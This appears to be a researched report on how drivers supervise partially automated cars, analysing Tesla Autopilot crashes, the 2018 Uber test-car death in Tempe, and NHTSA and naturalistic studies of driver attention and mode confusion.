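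NHTSA had judged the same design more favorably. In June 2016, because of the Williston crash, it opened an inquiry (PE16007) covering 43,781 cars, which it closed in January 2017. It identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no case in which either had failed to perform as designed.

NHTSA had good evidence that the limit in emergency braking exposed by the Williston crash was common across the industry. It tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. It also asked a dozen carmakers, and none said that their systems through the 2016 model year could brake for crossing traffic.

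The evidence on drivers was weaker. NHTSA accepted that a distraction of seven seconds or more, which it inferred had happened at Williston, was "uncommon, but foreseeable". Its guidance requires carmakers to design for inattentive drivers, so failing to account for a foreseeable distraction can be a defect. NHTSA decided that Tesla had met this duty because its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and had tested solutions. The NTSB objected that NHTSA had described the torque check without measuring whether it kept drivers engaged. NHTSA also hadn't examined how often owners misused Autopilot, although it could have used the cars' logs to find out.

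NHTSA also reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent per mile after cars received Autosteer. The agency counted all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so the figure doesn't measure the crash rate while drivers were using the system. Only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before Autosteer was installed.

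Part of the disagreement comes from the two agencies' different jobs. NHTSA was deciding whether to use its legal powers against a product, and it stressed that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The NTSB only makes recommendations and is free to criticize a design that works as its maker intended. But the agencies also disagreed about whether Tesla's monitoring kept drivers attentive. The later crashes support the NTSB's view. The car in the Mountain View crash already had the lockout that NHTSA had welcomed, and the driver used the phone without ever triggering the lockout.

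### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

The obvious remedy is to monitor the driver's eyes instead of the steering wheel. By 2018, Cadillac's Super Cruise used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head. A similar camera would probably have detected the Mountain View driver's phone use early in the trip, and perhaps that the Culver City driver was eating breakfast.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 paper by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars, Emma Tivesten and colleagues, suggests that this would not be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised driving assistance that was close to perfect. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a car or a garbage bag. The assistance did not deal with it, so the driver had to. The experimenters had staged the same situation that occurred at Culver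 City.

The researchers also tested reminders to keep supervising, and explicit instructions about what the system could not do and who was responsible. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to handle it, and they realized too late to avoid the collision that it wouldn't. On this account, a driver has to understand that he needs to act, and his gaze and hand position don't show whether he understands this.

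The 28 percent applies to one staged event and isn't an estimate of the share of real crashes that happen this way. With 76 drivers, the true rate for that event could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19 to 39 percent. Some drivers may have thought a garbage bag harmless enough to run over, or trusted that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track. But they had also just heard about the system's limits and knew that researchers were studying them, which should have made them more careful than a commuter.

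Gaze monitoring still has some use after this experiment, since most of the drivers avoided the object and nobody can react to a hazard while looking at a phone. The NTSB cited an earlier NHTSA study in which prompts after two seconds of inattention kept drivers more attentive than prompts after seven. But monitoring of either kind checks only whether the driver is able to respond. Victor and colleagues concluded that a system should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, for instance by sharing the steering. Emergency braking that recognizes more obstacles would also help, because it doesn't depend on what the driver believes. The NTSB asked NHTSA to add roadside barriers and crossing vehicles to its tests.

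### The four questions

In three of the four crashes the car never identified the hazard, and at Culver City it did so half a second before impact. The displays therefore could not show that anything was wrong. A blue steering-wheel symbol indicated that Autosteer was on, which remained true until the collision. The screen also showed the lane lines and vehicles that the car had detected, so a driver might in principle have noticed that a truck was missing from it, but only by looking away from the truck.

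The drivers' attention is best documented at Mountain View and Culver City, where both men were occupied with something else. At Williston and Delray Beach, the only evidence is that neither man reacted. The NTSB inferred inattention from this, which is the most likely explanation, especially at Williston, where the driver had hardly touched the wheel for half an hour. Victor's experiment allows another possibility, that one of them saw the truck and waited for the car to brake. No camera filmed either driver, and the logs can't show whether either saw the truck.

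The four drivers had Autopilot on and presumably knew it. NHTSA did find mode confusion in other Tesla crashes, among drivers who had tried and failed to switch on Autosteer or had accidentally overridden it. If the four drivers held a false belief, it was about what the system would do, and the Mountain View driver had good reason to know better.

All four hazards developed in less than ten seconds. By the stopping-time formula, a driver at 74 mph has to notice an obstacle at least 3.9 seconds before reaching it to stop in time, so the Williston driver could have looked away for about three of his seven seconds and still stopped. At Mountain View the driver had about 2.4 seconds to notice the swerve if he meant to stop, and somewhat longer if he steered back, as he had done before. An attentive driver could have stopped or steered back in time. The time available at Delray Beach is harder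 to judge because the truck did not stop before entering the road. Autopilot allowed the Mountain View driver three minutes without his hands on the wheel, about 30 times the interval between the swerve and the barrier.

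## Tempe, 2018: the test operator and the car that did not warn her

On the evening of 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the operator at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, for three weeks and paid her to watch the car, whereas the Tesla drivers were customers. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, much earlier than any of the Teslas' sensors had detected the hazard, but the car did not alert Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact.

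### An experimental car with one operator

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group fitted Volvo XC90s with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system could change lanes, turn and stop at traffic lights, but only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Uber was aiming for a car that needed no supervisor, but the 2018 version was still experimental, so each car carried an operator to take over when the system failed. The operator's job was therefore much like driving with Level 2 assistance.

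Uber's rules required operators to hover their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The system switched off immediately if they braked, steered or accelerated. Operators reported unusual events by tapping a tablet on the dashboard, which also showed the route and the car's movement along it.

Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the person in the passenger seat called out road signs, identified abnormal driving by the car and talked to the base. Then Uber introduced the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told investigators that this let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez, who had begun in the passenger role, switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder to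 watch television at work, and the NTSB pointed out that a second person could have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the first of her duties.

The XC90's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could recognize pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system would have priority.

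### The last six seconds

Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, doing about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg had set out from the wide median on the left, where there was no crosswalk, and was walking toward the car's lane. The table combines the car's log with the video of Vasquez.

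| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects an object, 44 mph | Looking down, since about 6 seconds |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No response | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No response | Looking down |
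| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it, 44 mph | Looking down |
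| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert, 43 mph | Looking down |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown, 40 mph | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System switches off, 39 mph | Steers left |
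| 0.7 after | | | 37 mph | Brakes |

The car lost about 5 mph before the impact, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

### Why the system kept losing her path

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, got the goal of continuing along that lane. When the classification changed, the system stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. If the new classification was "unknown", the object had no goal either, so the system assumed that it would stay where it was.

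A person pushing a bicycle may be hard to classify, and the system repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. Each change left it with a single position for her, so it could not calculate her direction. If the next reading produced the same classification, the system relied on an assumed goal and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, alongside the car. For four seconds, every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

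The positions the car's software ignored were enough to predict the collision. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, so she had walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace she would walk another 23 feet before the car arrived. She would then be about 43 feet from the median and in the car's lane, which ran from roughly 33 to 47 feet.

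A correct classification might not have been enough. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk, although it could project a jaywalker's path from their speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

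Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, the system recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran that test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied. The result shows that the changes dealt with this failure, but it is weaker evidence that the system would handle other unusual objects in the road.

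### One second without braking

The system first predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anything but an emergency stop. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. When the system detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, a step known as action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. The operator could also take over during that second.

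Uber wanted to avoid false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The concern was reasonable because needless hard braking would make rear-end crashes more likely, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

The car's response after the second was up is harder to defend. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car applied it. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so its braking was weakest in the most serious emergencies.

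The car did not alert Vasquez when the one-second delay began. Uber relied on her to see the hazard and act while the car did nothing. A false alert would have done less harm than a false emergency stop, though frequent false alerts might have taught operators to ignore them. An alert at that point would probably have made little difference that night, since she looked up about 0.2 seconds later. To help her, a warning would have had to come earlier, while the system was still switching its classification between vehicle and unknown object.

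### When the car could still have stopped

Police tests at the site showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, the stopping-time formula with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds gives:

t = 1.5 + 19.7/(2 × 9) ≈ 2.6 seconds

An attentive driver had to notice Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before the impact and be braking hard by 1.1 seconds before it.

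The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat from 5.6 seconds before impact onward. Four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle, dressed like Herzberg, from 637 feet away, though that officer knew to look for someone. The car in the crash was also coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact. That left the driver 2.8 seconds to react, or 4.5 if she saw Herzberg at the first opportunity.

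The NTSB put the deadline for full braking at about two seconds before impact, almost a second earlier than the formula gives. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from the time of impact, as though the car stayed at full speed while braking, so the operator had more time than the NTSB allowed. This strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

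Under Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to avoid the collision. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have brought it almost to a stop. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. But the delay mattered less than the failure to predict Herzberg's path, which took more than four seconds of the available time.

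Volvo simulated what its system would have done if Uber had left it on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations, often only because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 at the same speed either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

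### What the operator was looking at

About 15 minutes before the drive, Uber's camera filmed Vasquez in the garage taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent almost 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time, looking down toward that spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, along the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

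In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Most of the glances lasted less than three seconds, so she was repeatedly checking the road and finding nothing wrong. The last one lasted about five seconds. By the formula, a driver who could first see Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact had about 1.3 seconds to notice her.

Records that the police obtained from streaming companies show that Vasquez's account played a television program continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58, after 39 minutes on public roads, so the program had started a few minutes before the car left Uber's premises. That rules out the vigilance decrement as the main explanation. She set off with the program playing, presumably because completing this loop 73 times in autonomous mode had led her to expect uneventful drives.

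Vasquez told investigators her own phone had been in her purse and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone and only listening to the show. The video doesn't show which screen she was looking at, but on either account she was not watching the road.

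Nineteen minutes before the crash, in the trip's only announced handover, the system alerted Vasquez that it was switching itself off. She took the wheel three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and turned the system back on. One routine handover is weak evidence, but it suggests she could respond promptly to a signal even with the show playing. Three seconds would still have been too slow for any alert that came less than 2.5 seconds before impact, unless she reacted faster in an emergency.

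### What Uber checked

Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving. A poster beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait." According to the NTSB, the company classed any physical use of a phone in a moving test car as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal.

Enforcement was weaker. Managers could review the video from the inward-facing cameras but seldom did unless somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine, and retrained the other nine despite the stated penalty. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and because managers reviewed so little footage, 18 is likely to be well below the true number of violators.

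Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's footage before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company's records therefore cannot be used to determine whether she had streamed shows on earlier shifts.

The 37 earlier incidents, between September 2016 and March 2018, gave little warning of the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In only two did the test car hit something, once when it clipped a bent post in a bicycle lane and once when the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. Some of those trips must have included jaywalkers whom the car or its operator avoided, but the records don't show how often an operator had to step in.

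Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck project, emailed executives a safety warning. He wrote that the test cars were routinely in accidents that damaged them, and that some operators appeared not to have been properly vetted or trained. The technology news site The Information published the email in December 2018. It describes a wider problem than the NTSB's list of incidents does, though the list covers only cars in autonomous mode.

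The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees, but none had the sole job of assessing such risks. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. When testing resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, Uber put two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager.

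### The Safety Board's finding

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone." It listed three contributing failures by Uber:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

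The NTSB called all three a consequence of Uber's "inadequate safety culture." Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transportation department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. Toxicology tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the NTSB thought might have affected her judgment of the approaching car.

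Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued in an added statement that Uber had also been complacent, and that it had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well.

Arizona did not require developers who kept a person in the car to apply for permission or describe their safety measures, and Uber had submitted nothing. In guidance issued in July 2018, Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, asked developers to have a second person in the car above 25 mph or give a single operator extra training. Its officials said the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. The NTSB urged Arizona to require applications that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and urged NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments, which were voluntary.

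### The prosecution

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, laying off Vasquez and her colleagues.

The criminal case went to the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County because the Maricopa County office, which would normally have handled it, had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She recommended that the police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

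In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty. In July 2023, before trial, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Because of the plea, no court heard the full evidence or ruled on how to divide responsibility between Vasquez and Uber. The outcome was the reverse of the Air France case, in which the appeal court convicted the companies and said that nothing could be held against the pilots. The cases involved different legal systems and very different conduct, so neither outcome shows that the other was wrong.

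### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, which Elish first circulated in 2016 and published in 2019, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers at the expense of a person who had limited control over what happened. Elish's main examples were Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

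In both of those accidents the operators were trying to solve a problem they could not identify. At Three Mile Island the relief-valve light misled the crew, and the pilots of Air France 447 never recognized that the aircraft had stalled. By contrast, no instrument gave Vasquez false information about the road, and she could see it through the windscreen. She could have taken control by touching the brake or the wheel, and she had between 2.8 and 4.5 seconds to act. She knew the rule against phones and chose to play a show for the whole trip. If the argument requires an operator with little control over the outcome, the evidence that she was watching a video counts heavily against it.

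However, Vasquez had no control over the conditions that made her inattention fatal. Uber removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, built in a silent delay and left the camera footage unwatched. It had already caught 18 distracted operators, so it had good reason to expect more. Any one of several changes might have saved Herzberg that night, including an attentive operator, an active Volvo system or software that kept an object's history, but Vasquez could supply only the first. With hundreds of operators working alone on repetitive routes, one was likely to be looking at a phone sooner or later when the software failed.

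Elish's argument therefore describes the legal outcome better than it describes the crash. The NTSB put the operator's failure first while also assigning responsibility to the company and the state, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. She could have prevented the death by doing her job, so her conviction doesn't look like a case of blaming someone powerless. The stronger complaint is that no court examined whether the people who designed the job were also culpable.

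### The four questions

Unlike the plant at Three Mile Island and most of the Teslas, Uber's car had the information that its supervisor needed. It registered an object in the road ahead for 5.6 seconds, though it misclassified the object and predicted its path wrongly. The tablet beside Vasquez showed her the route but gave no sign that the system had detected something it could not consistently classify, and the system alerted her to the emergency one second after detecting it. The Volvo's own collision warning might have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond could have cut most of the car's speed before reaching Herzberg.

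Vasquez was looking at a screen for about a third of the drive and for five of the last six seconds. Investigators had much better evidence of this than they had for the Williston or Delray Beach drivers, because a camera was filming her face.

She does not seem to have been confused about the mode. She had switched the automated system on herself 19 minutes earlier, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of it was not a factor in the crash. If she held a false belief, it was probably that she could leave the car alone for a few seconds at a time, which had been true on her previous trips.

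An attentive driver would have seen Herzberg 2.8 seconds before the impact and taken about 1.5 seconds to react. The operator looked up with about one second left. She steered just before the impact, so her reaction was not slow, but by the time she looked up, no ordinary reaction could have stopped the car.

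## What 956 Tesla crash reports showed, 2021–2024

The video of Vasquez shows where one operator was looking before one crash. The largest body of evidence on how often drivers supervising automation look away, and whether many of them fail in the same way, comes from NHTSA. Between August 2021 and April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use.

The inquiry started with eleven crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a vehicle stopped at an emergency scene, as at Culver City. By June 2022, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), investigators were examining sixteen such crashes, all on controlled-access highways. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Eleven of the cars had recorded more detailed data. All eleven had detected hands on the wheel, but none of the drivers took evasive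 action between five and two seconds before impact. Only two of these drivers had received an alert in the last five minutes, so by the car's own test nearly all of them were paying attention.

### How NHTSA sorted the reports

NHTSA then widened the inquiry, numbered EA22002, from crashes at emergency scenes to crashes of any kind. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the 956 reports into two batches. The first covers 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022, which investigators studied using the cars' video, event recorders and data logs. The second covers 510 crashes from the following year, which Tesla reported under a standing order requiring carmakers to disclose such crashes. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts. They obtained video and logs for only some, and for the rest they rated their confidence by the evidence Tesla listed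 as existing.

| How NHTSA classed the crash | First batch | Second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| Set aside: too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 |
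| Set aside: test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The evidence is uneven across those rows because the better-documented first batch supplied about two thirds of the frontal crashes, but only half of the override crashes and little more than a third of the loss-of-traction crashes. NHTSA reported that the second batch led to similar conclusions.

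The proportions don't show how common each kind of crash is on the road. Frontal crashes fell from 32 percent of the first batch to 13 percent of the second, and a change in how reports reached the agency could explain the drop as easily as a change in the cars. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and 14 people died in them.

The loss-of-traction crashes are the weakest evidence about supervision, because an attentive driver might not have had time to prevent them. Typically the car lost its grip on a wet road, left its lane almost at once and hit a barrier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) instead faults Autopilot in these crashes because drivers could use it in conditions Tesla advised against. If the driver made a mistake, it was leaving the system on in the rain minutes earlier.

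### How long the hazard was in view

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first batch to estimate how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of those 109 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten seconds. By the stopping-time formula, a driver at 70 mph on a dry road has to notice a stationary obstacle about 3.7 seconds ahead to stop in time. The table applies that figure to NHTSA's counts.

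| Hazard visible for | Crashes | What an attentive driver at 70 mph could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | Stopped, even after looking elsewhere for six seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | Stopped on a dry road, with at least 1.3 seconds to spare |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Stopped if the hazard was visible for 3.7 seconds, otherwise slowed or steered |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Braked for half a second at most, and hit the obstacle at over 62 mph |

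So attentive drivers could have stopped in more than half of these crashes, and in some of the next 42. NHTSA doesn't say how those 42 were spread between two and five seconds. If they were spread evenly, about 18 were above 3.7 seconds, which would bring the total to 77 of 109, or about 70 percent. On a wet road the driver needs 5.4 seconds, so braking alone might not have prevented a few of the crashes in the second row.

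The calculation assumes that a driver recognizes a hazard as soon as it comes into view, which is optimistic. At 70 mph, an obstacle ten seconds away is more than 300 metres off, and at that distance a stopped truck looks much like a moving one. A driver may also take a few seconds to realize that a waiting vehicle is going to pull out. But many hazards were probably vehicles still moving in the same direction, and many crashes happened below 70 mph, both of which would give the driver more time. The 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more are the hardest to excuse on any assumption.

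Logs recorded how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent the driver did not steer or steered equally late. The two groups must overlap, so in at least 60 percent the driver neither braked nor steered before the final second. Hard braking for less than a second slows a car by less than 16 mph.

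One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the earlier crashes in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023 a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. After inspecting the car and the site, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time.

NHTSA inferred from this that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. That is probably right for most of them, but the logs would look the same whether a driver was reading a message or had seen the hazard and was waiting for the car to deal with it, as some drivers did in Victor's test-track experiment.

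The logs also don't reliably show where the drivers' hands were before the last second. In 37 of the 43 crashes of various kinds for which the 2022 review had log data, the car detected hands on the wheel in the last second, but some of those drivers may have grabbed it only when they saw the crash coming. The eleven emergency-scene crashes are better evidence that the torque check failed, because those drivers had gone for minutes without getting a warning.

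### Steering off, speed control on

The 111 override crashes are the clearest mode problem in the reports. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering it, usually until it ran off the road.

NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. A car can leave its lane in that time. If the driver's nudge leaves it pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, at 70 mph it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second, and in a 12-foot lane its wheels reach the line in under two seconds. A small steering movement could correct the drift, but a driver who thought Autosteer was still on had no reason to make one.

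The design made this mistake easy. Autopilot's reminder told drivers to apply a slight turning force to the wheel, which satisfied the torque check, but a stronger force switched Autosteer off. NHTSA also found that Autosteer resisted drivers' attempts to steer, so a driver who wanted to move over a little in the lane had to push against it until it gave way.

The only place a Model 3 driver could confirm whether the car was steering was the central touchscreen, which is beside the steering wheel and also shows the map, speed and music. Checking it meant looking away from the road, and drivers in these crashes had a few seconds at most.

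Unlike Tesla's, the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering when the driver steered and resumed it automatically when the driver stopped steering. A driver who misjudged the mode in one of those cars would usually find that the car was steering, whereas the same mistake in a Tesla left nobody steering.

Some of these drivers may not have been confused about the mode. NHTSA wrote that they "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer", and named drivers' disengagement from driving, together with the system's design, as the key contributor. A driver who knocked the wheel with a knee while looking at a phone may have had no belief about the mode at all. But confusion and inattention can occur together, because a driver who believes the car is steering has more reason to look at a phone. Tesla accepted that there was a problem of this kind, and the remedy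 in its December 2023 recall of every car with Autopilot was meant partly to reduce mode confusion.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and steered with a lot of authority, but that its check on the driver was weak. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this combination and thought the name Autopilot made matters worse, since other makers used words such as "assist" that suggest shared work. Tesla acknowledged in its recall filing that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the case, which by then covered about two million cars, and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked.

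### Where drivers look when nothing goes wrong

Crash reports leave out the drivers who looked away and got home safely, so researchers have also filmed people on ordinary trips.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first studied the moments when drivers choose to switch Autopilot off (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020, *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*). A later study by the same group compared drivers' glances with and without Autopilot around those moments. According to the summary in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022), glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, especially those down or toward the centre of the dashboard. The average glance lasted 0.3 seconds longer, and the proportion of glances over two seconds rose by 425 percent.

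According to the press report *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, 22 percent of glances down or toward the centre lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent in manual driving. Earlier studies of other makers' systems had found 8 to 11 percent, though with different drivers and cars. The Tesla drivers also did not make up for the extra glances by looking at the road for longer in between.

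Drivers' behaviour seems to change as soon as the system is on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* recorded 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after engaging Autopilot, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A vigilance decrement can't explain such an immediate change. The Delray Beach driver fits this pattern.

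Habits also develop over weeks. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024) lent 2020 Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Of these, 98 percent ended at the first stage, a silent message on the screen, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. In 126 cases, drivers used another part of the body, such as a knee.

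Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of reminders that escalated to a chime or beyond fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before the car made a noise. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking off the road (not counting the screen) rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended.

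In about half of the torque check's first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the check bothered drivers who were complying as well as missing some who weren't paying attention. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from traffic. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder appeared, but only 56 percent of the time while it was showing, mainly because they were looking at the screen.

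Drivers who ignored every warning were locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues expected few or no lockouts but recorded 16, 12 of them from one driver. Lockouts became rarer over the month, which is some evidence that a real penalty changes behaviour. But the researchers analysed only the seconds around reminders, not whole trips, and couldn't code the glances in about a third of the cases. A sample of 14 people is also too small to show how common drivers like the one with 12 lockouts are.

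Drivers of other makes behave in similar ways. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes a month-long study of 29 people driving Volvos. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and handled phones more often with partial automation on than without it. In one group, drivers were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time the system was on.

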